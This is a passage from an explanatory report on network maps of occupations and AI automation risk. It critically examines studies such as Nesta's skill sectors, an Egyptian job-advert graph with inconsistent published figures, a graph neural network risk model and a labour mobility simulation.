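The researchers took several steps to make the sectors less dependent on chance. They linked each occupation only to its most similar neighbours and, because there was no correct number of neighbours, tried 15, 20, 25, 30 and 60. They ran the Leiden method 200 times for each number, which produced 1,000 groupings. They then built a new network in which two occupations were linked more strongly the more often they had been grouped together. They ran Leiden on this network 100 times, got almost identical results, and chose the one that agreed best with the others. Finally, they repeated the procedure within each sector to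 find the sub-sectors, and checked and named the groups by hand.

This shows that the sectors are stable for one way of measuring similarity. Giving more weight to essential skills than to working conditions might still produce different sectors.

The sectors are quite different from official occupation groups. They score 0.27 for agreement with ISCO's broadest groups, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The sub-sectors score 0.48 against the next level down. ISCO separates jobs by skill level as well as by field, so it puts lawyers, legal secretaries and payroll clerks in three different major groups. Nesta has a single sub-sector for "assistants, clerks and legal workers" because such jobs involve similar work with documents and records.

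Official industry groups also differ because they classify people by what their employer produces. A hospital's accountant works in the health industry but belongs to Nesta's business and administration sector, along with accountants at banks and breweries. Nesta's grouping is often more useful for questions about AI, because accounting software can affect all of these accountants, wherever they work.

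Some placements look odd. Nesta puts amusement and recreation attendants in sales and services, but it puts attraction operators, who run fairground rides, in business and administration with process managers and supervisors. ISCO gives both jobs the same code. A map with thousands of nodes will contain some placements like this, so it helps to check a job's nearest neighbours as well as its sector name.

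High-risk jobs are concentrated in a few sectors. Kanders and colleagues scored 1,627 occupations and rated 217 as high risk. Of these 217, 87 are in business and administration and 48 are in sales and services, together 62% of the high-risk group. Only two are in manufacturing. The underlying scores measure how suitable tasks are for machine learning and treat physical work as hard to automate.

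### Are occupations becoming more alike?

If AI gives many jobs the same new skills, the boundaries between domains could blur. Suppose two jobs require ten different skills between them and share four, a Jaccard similarity of 0.4. If both start to require the same AI skill, they share five of 11, and the similarity rises to 0.45. If only one of them does, the similarity falls to 0.36.

Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, looked for such effects in online job adverts from ten countries, including Brazil, China, Germany, India and the United States. They collected adverts that mentioned AI or data skills from LinkedIn, Indeed and Glassdoor between December 2025 and May 2026. A language model extracted the skills and assigned each advert a US occupation code. The researchers then linked occupations by the number of skills they shared and calculated their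 Jaccard similarities.

Science, engineering and other technical occupations accounted for roughly 75–85% of the adverts in every country. Employers in these fields repeatedly asked for the same core skills, including Python, SQL, machine learning and data analysis. The Louvain method found two communities, one for technical work and one mainly for business and management. Data analysis was common in both, but most of the other leading skills differed. The modularity was only 0.030, so the communities were very weakly separated. Two other methods, including Leiden, produced the same two communities.

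Hilman and Koltai conclude that jobs which already use AI heavily are converging on a common set of skills, while the gap between them and other jobs is widening. But the job adverts they studied cover only six months, and they call the data a snapshot. The data show how similar the occupations were in early 2026, but not whether they had become more similar as AI spread. Testing that would require adverts collected in the same way at two or more dates, and a comparison of the average similarity at each date.

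The shared core is also less surprising given how they chose the adverts. Their search terms included Python, SQL, machine learning and data analysis, the same four skills they found at the centre of the network. Any adverts chosen for mentioning these skills will seem to share them. The low modularity has a similar weakness because, as Hilman and Koltai acknowledge, a few very common skills can link nearly every occupation to every other.

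Nordfors's CV data cover a longer period, from August 2022 to January 2026, and suggest that AI skills spread outwards. He found that people who worked with AI formed a recognisable group at the start, but this group dissolved as AI tools became mainstream. He also cites a 2025 report by the labour-market data company Lightcast, which found that 51% of job adverts asking for AI skills were outside information technology. This doesn't directly contradict Hilman and Koltai's 75–85%, since their technical group also includes engineers and scientists, but it makes AI skills look less confined to technical occupations.

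### What a cluster of red jobs means

A cluster of red jobs may mean that a whole domain is at risk. If AI learns to check records, every job that consists largely of checking records is exposed to the same change. But the jobs can also be red together because of how the map was made.

Clusters and risk scores often come from the same descriptions of work. Jobs with similar descriptions end up in the same cluster and get similar scores, so the scores would cluster even if they were wrong.

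The office jobs from the first section's toy graph show how this happens. All three need record checking and spreadsheets. The clerk also needs typing, the bookkeeper needs ledgers and tax rules, and the office manager needs budgeting and staff scheduling. Suppose each job's score is the percentage of its skills that AI can supply, and a rater decides that AI can supply typing, record checking, spreadsheets and ledgers. The last two columns show what happens if the rater is wrong about record checking.

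| Job | Score | Colour | Corrected score | Corrected colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | 100 | red | 67 | red |
| Bookkeeper | 75 | red | 50 | orange |
| Office manager | 50 | orange | 25 | green |

One mistaken judgement about record checking raised the scores of all three neighbouring jobs. A reader might take the three high scores as separate evidence that office work is at risk, even though much of that evidence comes from the same judgement.

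The same problem affects published maps. Frank found that his physical community had higher automation scores than his cognitive one, using both Frey and Osborne's probabilities and a second set of estimates based on OECD data. But Frey and Osborne calculated their probabilities from nine O*NET variables, including negotiation and manual dexterity, and Frank also formed his communities from O*NET, so some difference in scores was likely from the start. The OECD-based estimates add little evidence because Arntz and colleagues fitted them to Frey and Osborne's. Most of the recent scores rate desk work as more exposed, so using them would give the cognitive community the higher scores without changing any links between jobs.

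Some of the clustering in Nesta's map comes from copied data. ESCO divides work more finely than O*NET, so the crosswalk often matches several ESCO occupations to one O*NET occupation and gives them all its score. Animators, animation layout artists and 3D modellers all score 3.74 out of 5 because they inherit the score for "multimedia artists and animators". They also inherit that occupation's O*NET working conditions, which make up a quarter of Nesta's similarity measure. These jobs are therefore bound to look alike in both risk and content, and they appear on the map as a small cluster of high-risk jobs although only one O*NET occupation was scored. Kanders and colleagues warn that the crosswalk can hide differences between such jobs.

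Shuffling the scores among the jobs would show whether red jobs cluster more than chance predicts, but not why. A better check would take the links and the scores from different sources. For example, a researcher could link jobs by workers' moves between them and colour the jobs by records of AI use. If the red jobs still clustered, shared descriptions would be a less likely explanation. Linking the jobs by O*NET skills would be less convincing, because Anthropic's and Microsoft's measures of observed use also rely on O*NET to connect AI use to occupations.

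An early test of the Louvain method checked its communities against independent evidence. Blondel and colleagues applied the method to 2.6 million customers of a Belgian phone company, using only records of who called whom. It found 36 communities with more than 10,000 members, and in all but one of them, over 85% of the members spoke the same language. Because language was not used to build the network, the match was good evidence that the communities were real.

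If AI takes over record checking, vacancies or hours should fall in the cluster of red jobs that depend on it, and fall further at firms that adopt the software than at similar firms that don't. The shared skill probably isn't the reason if jobs with equally high scores but little record checking decline just as much. The comparison between firms matters because related jobs often depend on the same customers. Electricians, plumbers and site managers can all lose work in a housing slump, regardless of AI.

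## What does one complete map look like, from job adverts to conclusions?

The map of Egypt by Dawoud and colleagues combines all the steps described so far. The researchers turned job adverts into a graph, scored each advert for automation risk, divided the graph into communities, and looked for moves from riskier jobs to safer ones. Their two main findings are that 20.9% of the adverts are for high-risk jobs and that only 24.4% of those have a realistic route to a safer job. They published enough detail for readers to check much of the arithmetic, and some of it is wrong.

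### The adverts

The 9,978 adverts appeared on three job sites between January and October 2024. Wuzzuf, Egypt's largest job site, supplied 5,847 of them, LinkedIn supplied 2,891 and Forasna supplied 1,247. (These figures add up to 9,985, seven more than the stated total.) The researchers removed duplicates by comparing job titles and employers.

The map was meant to represent every major occupational group in the formal economy, but 81% of its adverts are for professionals or managers. These two groups make up only about 15% of the people with a recorded occupation in the Economic Research Forum's *Labor Force Survey, LFS 2024* (2025). Craft workers make up 19% of the people in the survey and farm workers 18%, but the map has only 63 craft adverts and too few farm adverts to report. The survey figures are raw counts that don't adjust for who took part, but adjusting them is unlikely to close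 such a large gap.

### From adverts to a graph

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, listed the activities and tools in each advert. It found 8.7 items per advert on average, many of them different wordings of the same thing.

To merge these wordings, the researchers converted each phrase into an embedding and used leader–follower clustering. In its usual form, this method takes one phrase at a time and compares it with the first phrase, or "leader", of each existing cluster. If the phrase is similar enough to a leader, it joins that cluster; otherwise, it starts a new one. For the Egyptian map, the cosine similarity had to exceed 0.88 for a phrase to join a cluster.

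Comparing each phrase with the leader prevents long chains of merges, but two phrases in the same cluster can still be quite different. If both have a similarity of 0.88 to the leader but differ from it in opposite directions, their similarity to each other is only 2 × 0.88² − 1, or about 0.55. Merging can also remove differences in skill level. In the researchers' example, "Excel" and "Advanced Excel" become one skill, so an advert for a beginner and one for an expert get the same edge.

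The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.88 after testing different values on 500 pairs of phrases they had labelled by hand. Precision is the share of merged pairs that belong together, and recall is the share of pairs belonging together that the method merges.

| Similarity cut-off | Clusters | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 12,847 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.85 | 15,623 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 0.88 | 19,766 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
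| 0.91 | 24,512 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 0.94 | 31,456 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

On these figures, 0.88 is a sensible choice because its precision is nearly perfect and its recall is only slightly lower than at 0.85. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025), which matched US adverts to ESCO skills, found a similar pattern, with very accurate matches above 0.90 and markedly less accurate ones below 0.87. But that project used a different embedding model, so the same number may not mean the same degree of similarity.

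The finished graph has 19,766 activities and 84,346 edges linking them to job adverts. On average, an advert has 8.45 activities and an activity appears in about 4.3 adverts.

### How the adverts get their scores

The risk scores come from a separate list of tasks. Dawoud, Habashy and colleagues (2026), in *Redefinition of Work in Egypt*, describe the method in more detail and apply it to 28,311 adverts from 2025. They had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, process each advert in three steps:

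1. Extract between one and 15 tasks.
2. Label each task as primary (weight 60), secondary (30) or ancillary (10).
3. Judge whether generative AI could automate each task, with a reason for each answer.

The weights are then scaled so that they add up to 100 for each job, and the score is the total weight of the automatable tasks:

ρ(j) = sum of w(t) over the automatable tasks t of job j

On the map, orange starts at a score of 30 and red at 60.

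The formula in the graph study can be read in two ways. Suppose an office job has one primary task, entering records, which AI can automate, and four secondary tasks and one ancillary task, which it can't. If each task gets its own weight before scaling, the score is 60/(60 + 4 × 30 + 10), or about 32%, and the job is orange. If the four secondary tasks share a single weight of 30, the score is 60% and the job is red.

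Each task also gets a yes or no, so a task that AI could half finish counts either fully or not at all. This can cause large jumps in the scores of adverts with few tasks.

Economists at the Egyptian Center for Economic Studies (ECES), where the researchers work, checked a random sample of the model's output and agreed with it more than 90% of the time. The graph study also mentions calibrating the scores against O\*NET, with an agreement score of 0.78, but doesn't describe the comparison. Neither check tested whether AI can do the tasks.

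Another model might have given different answers, as Yin and colleagues found with Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. Even the more stable rubric in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* gave average scores from 29.0 to 33.1, depending on the model. A four-point difference can change the colour of a job close to a cut-off.

ECES's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) describes the index as a measure of how the content of jobs may change. That description fits the calculation better than the graph study's "probability of displacement".

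### Which adverts are red

Clerical adverts have the largest high-risk share, at 47.3%, but there are far more high-risk adverts for professional jobs. The last column below is each group's number of adverts multiplied by its high-risk share.

| Group | Adverts | High-risk share | High-risk adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 4,954 | 23.4% | 1,159 |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 1,049 | 34.9% | 366 |
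| Managers | 3,137 | 9.0% | 282 |
| Clerical support workers | 474 | 47.3% | 224 |
| Service and sales workers | 261 | 19.2% | 50 |
| Craft workers | 63 | 7.9% | 5 |
| Machine operators | 17 | 18.8% | 3 |

These counts add up to the 2,089 high-risk adverts that the researchers report. Professionals account for 55% of them and clerical workers for 11%. The researchers recommend emergency retraining for clerical workers, which makes sense given the share of clerical adverts that are high-risk, but about nine in ten high-risk adverts are for other occupations.

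The large share of professionals mostly reflects who advertises online. If each group kept its high-risk share but was as large as in the labour force survey, professionals would make up less than a fifth of high-risk workers. This is only a rough illustration, because the high-risk share for machine operators comes from 17 adverts.

The average score for clerical adverts is quite stable across samples, at 54.6% in the graph study and 52.0% in the larger 2025 sample. *The Emerging 'Hybrid Professional'* (Dawoud and Habashy, 2026) applied the index to 23,739 adverts from the United Arab Emirates and found a clerical average of 53.8%. All three figures come from the same method, so they would share any bias in it. Scores also vary widely within clerical work. In the 2025 sample, general and keyboard clerks score 70.4 and customer service clerks 44.2.

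Scores for manual and service work are much less stable. Between the 2024 and 2025 samples, the average fell from 37.1 to 22.5 for service and sales workers and from 26.8 to 15.8 for craft workers.

The graph study also looks for low-risk adverts within high-risk occupations, which is useful because an average can hide them. Among financial associates, 76 adverts score 60 or more and 25 score 40 or less. The researchers conclude that about a quarter of these jobs are already safe. But that quarter is 25 out of 101, the total of the two groups, so either no adverts score between 40 and 60 or the calculation leaves them out. The study also counts scores up to 40 as low risk here, but only scores below 30 elsewhere.

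### Communities and bridge skills

The Louvain method found 162 communities with a modularity of 0.847. The previous section's formula gives about 0.49 for a random network with the same number of jobs, activities and edges. The gap suggests the Egyptian domains are real, although the formula is only a rough guide for a graph in which jobs link only to activities. Any activity that appears in only one advert also raises modularity automatically, because it falls in the same community as that advert. The researchers don't report a comparison with shuffled data.

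The largest communities match familiar fields such as sales and marketing, software, and hospitality. Of the eight communities the researchers list, finance and clerical work have the highest average risk, at 51.3% each. The researchers call workers in these two communities "trapped" because their skills are both automatable and hard to transfer. But on the researchers' own measure of cohesion, software and hospitality score highest and clerical work scores second-lowest, so by this measure clerical skills should be among the easier ones to transfer.

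A bridge skill is one that jobs in different communities need. The researchers measure bridging by counting "connection pairs", the pairs of jobs from different communities that a skill connects:

C(s) = sum over pairs of different communities c, c′ of n(c, s) × n(c′, s)

Here n(c, s) is the number of jobs in community c that need skill s. In the paper's example, a skill needed by 10 finance jobs and 20 IT jobs creates 10 × 20 = 200 connections. If all 30 jobs were in finance, the skill would create none.

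The published scores don't follow this formula. For all ten skills in the ranking, the score is n(n − 1), where n is the number of jobs that need the skill. That is the number of ways to pick one of these jobs and then another, whatever their communities, so the ranking reflects only how many jobs need each skill. Project planning and scheduling ranks first. Another table shows that 577 jobs need it, and its score is 577 × 576 = 332,352 connection pairs. The second-ranked skill, contact centre customer service, has 529 × 528 = 279,312. The skill in the example would score 30 × 29 = 870 whether or not it connected finance to IT.

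The researchers also define betweenness centrality, which measures how often a skill lies on the shortest path between other nodes, but publish no values for it. Their "PageRank-style" importance score is the number of jobs that need a skill multiplied by the number of occupational categories it appears in.

The number of categories a skill appears in is the best published evidence of bridging. Contact centre customer service and quality engineering management each appear in 27 categories, compared with 15 for project planning and ten for sales team leadership, which ranks third for connection pairs. The researchers call the first two skills "universal passports". That is an exaggeration, because the average advert lists more than eight activities, and having one of them won't get someone the job.

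### The rule for a realistic move

The researchers count a move as realistic only if the two jobs share at least three activities and the transfer rate is at least 50%. The new job must also have a lower risk score than the old one.

The researchers found 4,534 such moves, which start from only 509 of the 2,089 high-risk adverts. They call this share, 24.4%, coverage. They conclude that the other 75.6% of "workers" face a structural barrier and need substantial reskilling. But the graph contains adverts, not workers, and someone who already holds a high-risk job may have skills that no advert mentions.

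The rule only requires the new job to have a lower risk score than the old one, so a move from 78 to 77 could pass. The average drop is much larger, at 48.1 points. The rule also allows moves within an occupation. One of the researchers' five main examples is an ordinary promotion from medical representative to senior medical representative, which may not help if AI reduces demand for the whole occupation.

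The first section's example, the move from data-entry clerk to administrative manager, passes easily even though the clerk lacks 35 of the manager's 40 activities. Given the Jaccard similarity of 12%, the clerk's advert must list six to eight activities. Five of these are shared with the manager's, so the transfer rate is between 63% and 83%. If the rule also required the worker to have half of the new job's skills, the clerk would fall 15 activities short.

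This rule puts long adverts at a disadvantage. Suppose two employers advertise the same clerical job. The first lists six activities, three of which also appear in an advert for an office manager, so the transfer rate is 50% and the move passes. The second lists 12 activities and shares four with the manager's advert, one more than the first, but the transfer rate is only 33% and the move fails. No realistic move in the study shares more than eight activities, so an advert with 17 has no route. Some of the 75.6% may lack a route only because the employer wrote a detailed advert.

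### How the cut-off determines coverage

The researchers published results for several minimum transfer rates. All the rows below require at least three shared activities. The second column gives the most activities an advert can list and still pass with exactly three shared.

| Minimum transfer | Longest list that passes | High-risk adverts with a route | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any length | 1,281 | 61.3% |
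| 30% | 10 | 1,277 | 61.1% |
| 40% | 7 | 824 | 39.4% |
| 50% | 6 | 509 | 24.4% |
| 60% | 5 | 182 | 8.7% |

The second column shows why coverage hardly changes at first and then drops steeply. With no minimum, 88% of the moves share exactly three activities. A 30% minimum rejects such a move only if the original advert lists more than ten activities, and few do. A 40% minimum also rejects these moves when the advert lists eight, nine or ten activities, and the average advert is close to that length.

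The researchers defend the 50% minimum by arguing that a realistic move should use most of what a worker can already do. This is reasonable, because with no minimum the average transfer rate is only 35.7%, so a figure of 61.3% would make moving look too easy. But the study has no data on actual career changes to support choosing 50% over 40%, and that choice changes coverage by 15 percentage points.

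They justify the minimum of three shared skills by saying that "OECD data" show that moves with fewer need at least 18 months of retraining, but they give no reference. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has studied the subject, but its *A digital world of work* compares occupations by workers' literacy, numeracy and use of skills such as management and communication, not by counting shared skills. Its *Occupational mobility, skills and training needs* divides retraining into periods of up to six months, one year and three years, with no boundary at 18 months.

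The OECD's results also depend heavily on the cut-off for training time. With at most six months of training, 20% to 50% of high-risk occupations have an acceptable move to a safer one, depending on the group of countries. With up to a year, the range is 65% to 80%. Unlike the Egyptian rule, the OECD's definition of "acceptable" excludes moves with large pay cuts.

Coverage in the Egyptian study may also be too low because the method misses some merges. Its recall of 0.78 means it leaves 22% of matching pairs separate. Suppose an advert lists six activities and shares three of them with a safer job, but the employers word all three differently. The move passes only if the method merges all three pairs. If each pair independently has a 78% chance of being merged, this happens 0.78³, or about 47%, of the time. This is a worst case, because identical wordings always match. Wrong merges would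 raise coverage by creating false routes, but with a precision of 0.99 there should be fewer of them.

Coverage also depends on sample size, because adding more adverts can give a high-risk job new destinations without removing any it already has. Coverage would probably rise if the researchers collected adverts for two years instead of ten months, even if Egypt's labour market didn't change.

### Would one skill open many routes?

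The researchers counted how often workers lack each skill across the 4,534 moves. The most common gap is process improvement, which workers lack in 708 moves (15.6%). The researchers recommend a three- to six-month training programme in process improvement for workers who already have a realistic route, and say a single programme could "unlock the largest number of safe career destinations".

The count doesn't show whether training creates new routes, because all 4,534 moves already pass the test without the missing skill. To find out, the researchers would have to add process improvement to the skills of the 1,580 adverts that have no route and count how many then pass.

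They also say that the five most common gaps account for over 70% of the moves. They got this figure by adding the five percentages, which counts some moves more than once if they lack several of the skills. The true figure lies somewhere between that total and 15.6%, which would be the share if every move that lacked any of the other four skills also lacked process improvement.

### Figures that contradict each other

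Several numbers in the study have two different published values.

| Quantity | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that need project planning and scheduling | 577 | 1,154 |
| Average risk for machine operators | 36.9% | 51.8% |
| Moves with three shared skills and no minimum transfer | 65,643 | 11,388 |
| Size of the largest community | 1,933 | 2,156 |
| Most activities in any one job | 17 | 40 |
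| Most high-risk adverts with a route to the same job | 100 at most | 498 |

Some of these may be slips. The second value for project planning is exactly twice the first, as it is for the other nine skills in that ranking, so the researchers probably counted each job twice. The values for machine operators matter more. In the text, the researchers give an average of 51.8%, the second highest of any group, and call it consistent with factory automation around the world, but in their table the average is 36.9% and ranks fifth. The 2025 sample has 235 adverts for machine operators, compared with 17 in the other sample, and their average there is only 12.25. Neither sample gives much support to the claim about factory automation.

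The last row undermines the study's list of "safe harbours", the jobs supposedly easiest for workers in high-risk jobs to reach. In one table, no destination is reachable from more than 100 high-risk adverts. In the next, administrative manager ranks first, reachable from 498, and nine other jobs are reachable from at least 412 each. These ten account for 4,381 of the 4,534 moves, leaving 153 for the other 1,674 destinations, which is too few because each needs at least one.

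The similarity scores in the list are also impossible. Administrative manager is listed with 40 activities and an average Jaccard similarity of 0.51 with the jobs that lead to it. That would require more than 20 shared activities on average, but the two jobs in any realistic move share at most eight. Seven of the ten "safe" jobs also score between 30% and 40%, which makes them orange by the study's cut-offs.

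This list is therefore too unreliable to use, including its advice to make human resources service delivery manager a priority for retraining because it has a risk score of 4.3% and 418 routes. The error doesn't necessarily affect the 24.4% figure, because the counts behind it are consistent with the published averages. Dividing the 4,534 moves by 509 starting adverts gives 8.9 moves per advert, and dividing them by 1,684 destinations gives 2.7 per destination, as published.

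### What the 0.74% error rate covers

The audit of merged phrases is one of the best parts of the study. The researchers checked 1,085 clusters by hand, published the results by cluster size, and described the kinds of mistake. They found eight serious errors (0.74%), all involving tools. One, for example, merged the design programs Affinity Designer and Affinity Photo. None of the 565 activity clusters had a serious error, which matters more here because the moves depend on shared activities. Another 40 clusters grouped related but slightly different terms, and counting these as errors would raise the rate to 4.4%.

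The researchers use this result to support much broader claims. In the abstract, they apply the 0.74% to all 84,346 links between jobs and skills, and in the executive summary they say it ensures the recommended pathways are "real and actionable". But the audit covered only clusters with at least two wordings, which make up 3,663 of the 19,766 activities. It checked whether the phrases in a cluster belonged together, so it couldn't detect phrases that had been wrongly left out. It also didn't check whether Gemini had read the adverts correctly.

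The error rate doesn't cover the risk scores either. Even if every merge were correct, an advert could still be red because the model's estimate of what AI can do was wrong.

It also doesn't show whether workers make these moves. Dawson and colleagues tested their measure against job changes in Australia, but the Egyptian study has no comparable test. The researchers suggest following real careers in future work. They also suggest adding wages, because a move can currently count as realistic even if it halves a worker's pay.

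## Does the network reveal risk that a list of scores would miss?

A list of scores treats each job separately, but a job's neighbours in the network can matter in two ways. First, they may help estimate the job's own risk. In the first section's toy graph, the office manager scores only 30, but both neighbouring jobs are red, so the 30 may be too low. Second, they can affect the manager's prospects even if the 30 is right, because clerks and bookkeepers who lose their jobs may apply for managers' posts. The evidence for the first idea comes from machine learning, and for the second mostly from simulations.

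### Estimating a score from a job's neighbours

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that describes each node partly by its neighbours. On an occupation–skill graph, it works like this:

1. Give every job and skill a list of numbers, such as an embedding of its description.
2. For each node, average the lists of its neighbours.
3. Combine this average with the node's own list, using weights that the model learns.
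4. Repeat. After one round, a job's numbers reflect its skills. After two, they also reflect the other jobs that need those skills.
5. Turn each job's final numbers into a probability of automation. Training adjusts the weights so that jobs with known labels get the right answer as often as possible.

In simplified form, one round is:

new(v) = combine[old(v), σ(W × average of old(n) over the neighbours n of v)]

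W is the table of learned weights, and σ is a function that lets the model learn more complicated patterns than weighted sums.

The toy graph shows the effect with one number per job and no learned weights. Suppose the number measures how much of a job's description is about paperwork: 0.9 for the clerk, 0.6 for the bookkeeper and 0.3 for the office manager. In the first round, each skill gets the average of the numbers for the jobs that need it. Record checking and spreadsheets get 0.6, while budgeting and staff scheduling, which only the manager needs, get 0.3. In the second round, the manager's four skills average 0.45, and averaging that with the manager's own 0.3 gives 0.375. The clerk's number falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in the same way.

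The shared skills have brought the two jobs' risk estimates closer together. This improves the estimates if jobs with similar skills face similar risks, but makes them worse for a job that is safer than others with similar skills, for example because the law requires a person to sign off the work.

### A test on 11 occupations

In *Being Automated or Not?*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2022) built a model of this kind from O\*NET data. Their graph has 910 occupations, 135 skills and 13,222 edges. The numbers for each occupation come from the text of its task statements, and those for each skill from the words in its name.

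The labels came from earlier expert assessments, including Frey and Osborne's. Xu and colleagues selected 112 occupations that weren't too similar, half labelled automatable and half not. They used 80% of these to train the model, 10% to tune it and 10% to test it.

The graph model labelled 90.9% of the test occupations correctly. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, was the best of the four comparison methods, with 85.7%. These methods used the same descriptions of tasks and skills but not the structure of the graph, so Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the graph.

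The test is too small to support that conclusion. A tenth of 112 occupations is about 11, and 90.9% is ten out of 11. One more mistake would have reduced the accuracy to 81.8%, which is lower than AdaBoost's. The published results for the comparison methods fit a test on 28 occupations (85.7% is 24 out of 28), so the methods don't seem to have been evaluated on the same test set.

Xu and colleagues then used the model to score the other 798 occupations. The top ten scores range only from 0.7002, for file clerks, to 0.6938. With a cut-off of 0.69, they counted 230 occupations as at risk, about a quarter of all 910. With Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.7, only file clerks would have counted.

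### The model learns its labels

A larger test wouldn't solve the problem with the labels, which are experts' opinions about what machines can do. Suppose the experts label every job that involves persuasion as safe. A model that learns this rule perfectly will get 100% on the test, even if AI is already replacing people in those jobs.

The model gives customer service representatives a risk of 0.1% and computer programmers 8.15%, yet these two occupations now have the highest scores on Anthropic's observed-use measure. Xu and colleagues trace the low score for customer service to the experts' rules, which treat persuading people and resolving disputes as hard to automate.

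They also checked the model against the 29 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected to lose the most jobs between 2020 and 2030. The model gave 76% of them a risk above 50%. But all 29 were expected to decline, so the comparison doesn't show how many growing occupations also scored above 50%. The list is also a forecast, and a model meant to predict displacement would need labels based on jobs that people actually lost to technology.

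Xu's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Technology Sydney, *Granular AI Risk Modelling from Tasks to Occupations And Workforce Implications*, presents the same graph model as a way to study how risk "diffuses across interdependent jobs". But the model only spreads information through the graph to calculate scores. It has no time periods and doesn't represent events such as a laid-off clerk applying to be a bookkeeper. High scores for two linked jobs therefore don't show that job losses in one would cause losses in the other.

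### How displaced workers compete

Studying that kind of spread requires a model of people looking for work. *Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) simulates job seekers in the United States. Its network links 464 occupations by workers' moves between 2010 and 2017, not by shared skills. If 5% of the people who left dispatching for another occupation became truck drivers, the weight of the edge from dispatcher to truck driver reflects that 5%. The edge from truck driver to dispatcher can have a different weight.

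The simulation repeats the same steps in each round:

1. Employers dismiss some workers and open some vacancies. Part of this is random. The rest depends on whether an occupation has more or fewer posts than employers want.
2. Each unemployed worker applies for one vacancy.
3. Each vacancy that has applicants goes to one of them at random.
4. Everyone else stays unemployed until the next round, and vacancies without applicants stay open.

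Three equations keep count of the workers and vacancies in each occupation:

employed next round = employed now − dismissed + hired

unemployed next round = unemployed now + dismissed − found work

vacancies next round = vacancies now + opened − filled

Where people apply depends on past moves and current vacancies. The probability that an unemployed worker from occupation i applies to occupation j is:

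q(i, j) = v(j) × A(i, j) / [sum over k of v(k) × A(i, k)]

Here v(j) is the number of vacancies in occupation j, and A(i, j) is the strength of the edge from i to j. Workers can also apply for vacancies in their old occupation. Suppose a clerk can apply only to bookkeeping, which has 30 vacancies and an edge of 0.2, or to office management, which has 10 vacancies and an edge of 0.3. Multiplying vacancies by edge strength gives 6 and 3, so the clerk applies to bookkeeping two-thirds of the time.

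Automation enters the simulation by changing how many workers employers want. In the main scenario, the researchers treat Frey and Osborne's probability for an occupation as the share of its work that machines take over. They then assume that everyone works shorter hours, so that the total number of jobs stays the same. An earlier version of the study, del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019), *Automation and occupational mobility*, gives the calculation, which amounts to:

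target(i) = total jobs × n(i)(1 − p(i)) / [sum over k of n(k)(1 − p(k))]

Here n(i) is the number of workers in occupation i before automation, and p(i) is the occupation's probability of automation. Suppose an economy has two occupations of 100 workers each, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Automation leaves 20% of the work in the first and 80% in the second. Dividing the 200 jobs in that proportion gives 40 jobs in the first occupation and 160 in the second. The simulation spreads this change over 30 years, with most of it happening within about ten years.

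These are assumptions, not predictions. Frey and Osborne's probabilities don't measure shares of work, and the researchers say they treat them as shares for simplicity. Keeping the number of jobs constant is still useful, because any rise in unemployment must then come from the difficulty of moving between occupations.

### Equal scores, different unemployment

An unemployed worker has more trouble finding a job when the neighbouring occupations are red, because those occupations have fewer vacancies and their own displaced workers are looking for jobs too. In the invented example below, data-entry clerks and hospital receptionists have the same score. The clerks usually move to bookkeeping and payroll, which are both red, while the receptionists usually move to care work and nursing support, which are both green.

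| | Data-entry clerks | Hospital receptionists |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Unemployed workers | 100 | 100 |
| Vacancies in the jobs they move to | 50 | 100 |
| Other applicants for those vacancies | 150 | 50 |
| Vacancies filled this round | about 50 | about 78 |
| Chance of being hired this round | 20% | 52% |

If s applicants choose at random among v vacancies, the expected number of vacancies filled is approximately:

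v × [1 − exp(−s/v)]

For the receptionists, this is 100 × [1 − exp(−1.5)], or about 78 filled vacancies. The rest stay open because nobody happens to choose them. Dividing 78 by the 150 applicants gives each a 52% chance of being hired. A list of scores would rank the clerks and the receptionists next to each other.

In the full simulation, the unemployment rate rises from 5.3% to a peak of 6.7%, even though the total number of workers employers want stays the same. If workers could move to any occupation equally easily, it would rise only from 4.1% to 4.7%. The limits on movement therefore more than double the increase, from 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

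The results for individual occupations often differ from what you would expect from their scores. The table shows how long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks) changes during the automation period.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in long-term unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | about 0.72 | up 21% |
| Pharmacy aides | about 0.72 | down 17% |
| Statistical technicians | above 0.6 | down |
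| Childcare workers | below 0.2 | up |
| Electricians | below 0.2 | up |

These are relative changes, so a 21% rise would bring a rate of 2% to about 2.4%. If workers could move anywhere, occupations with equal probabilities would have equal changes, so the gap between dispatchers and pharmacy aides comes entirely from the network. Pharmacy aides and statistical technicians can move fairly easily into growing occupations. Childcare workers and electricians are in growing occupations, but many workers displaced from other occupations can apply for the same jobs.

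The researchers think overall unemployment rises so much because high-risk occupations are often linked to each other, which leaves some workers without good alternatives. They shuffled the probabilities among the occupations, and the results supported this explanation. They also added links between occupations with similar work activities to imitate retraining, and this reduced the harm.

How much the network matters depends on the scores. In a second scenario, the researchers used Brynjolfsson and colleagues' scores for how suitable each occupation is for machine learning. These vary much less between occupations, so few jobs had to move between them, and total unemployment barely changed. Occupations with similar scores still had different outcomes. Under Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the network was more likely to harm low-paid occupations, but this pattern disappeared in the second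 scenario. Neither set of scores was designed for language models, so the simulation doesn't show which occupations generative AI would put in the dispatchers' position.

### How much of this has support from data?

The links in the mobility model come from real job changes, and the researchers tuned the model to reproduce how US unemployment and vacancies moved together between 2008 and 2018. But the rise in unemployment and the results for dispatchers and other occupations are simulated, and the researchers didn't test them against a real wave of automation.

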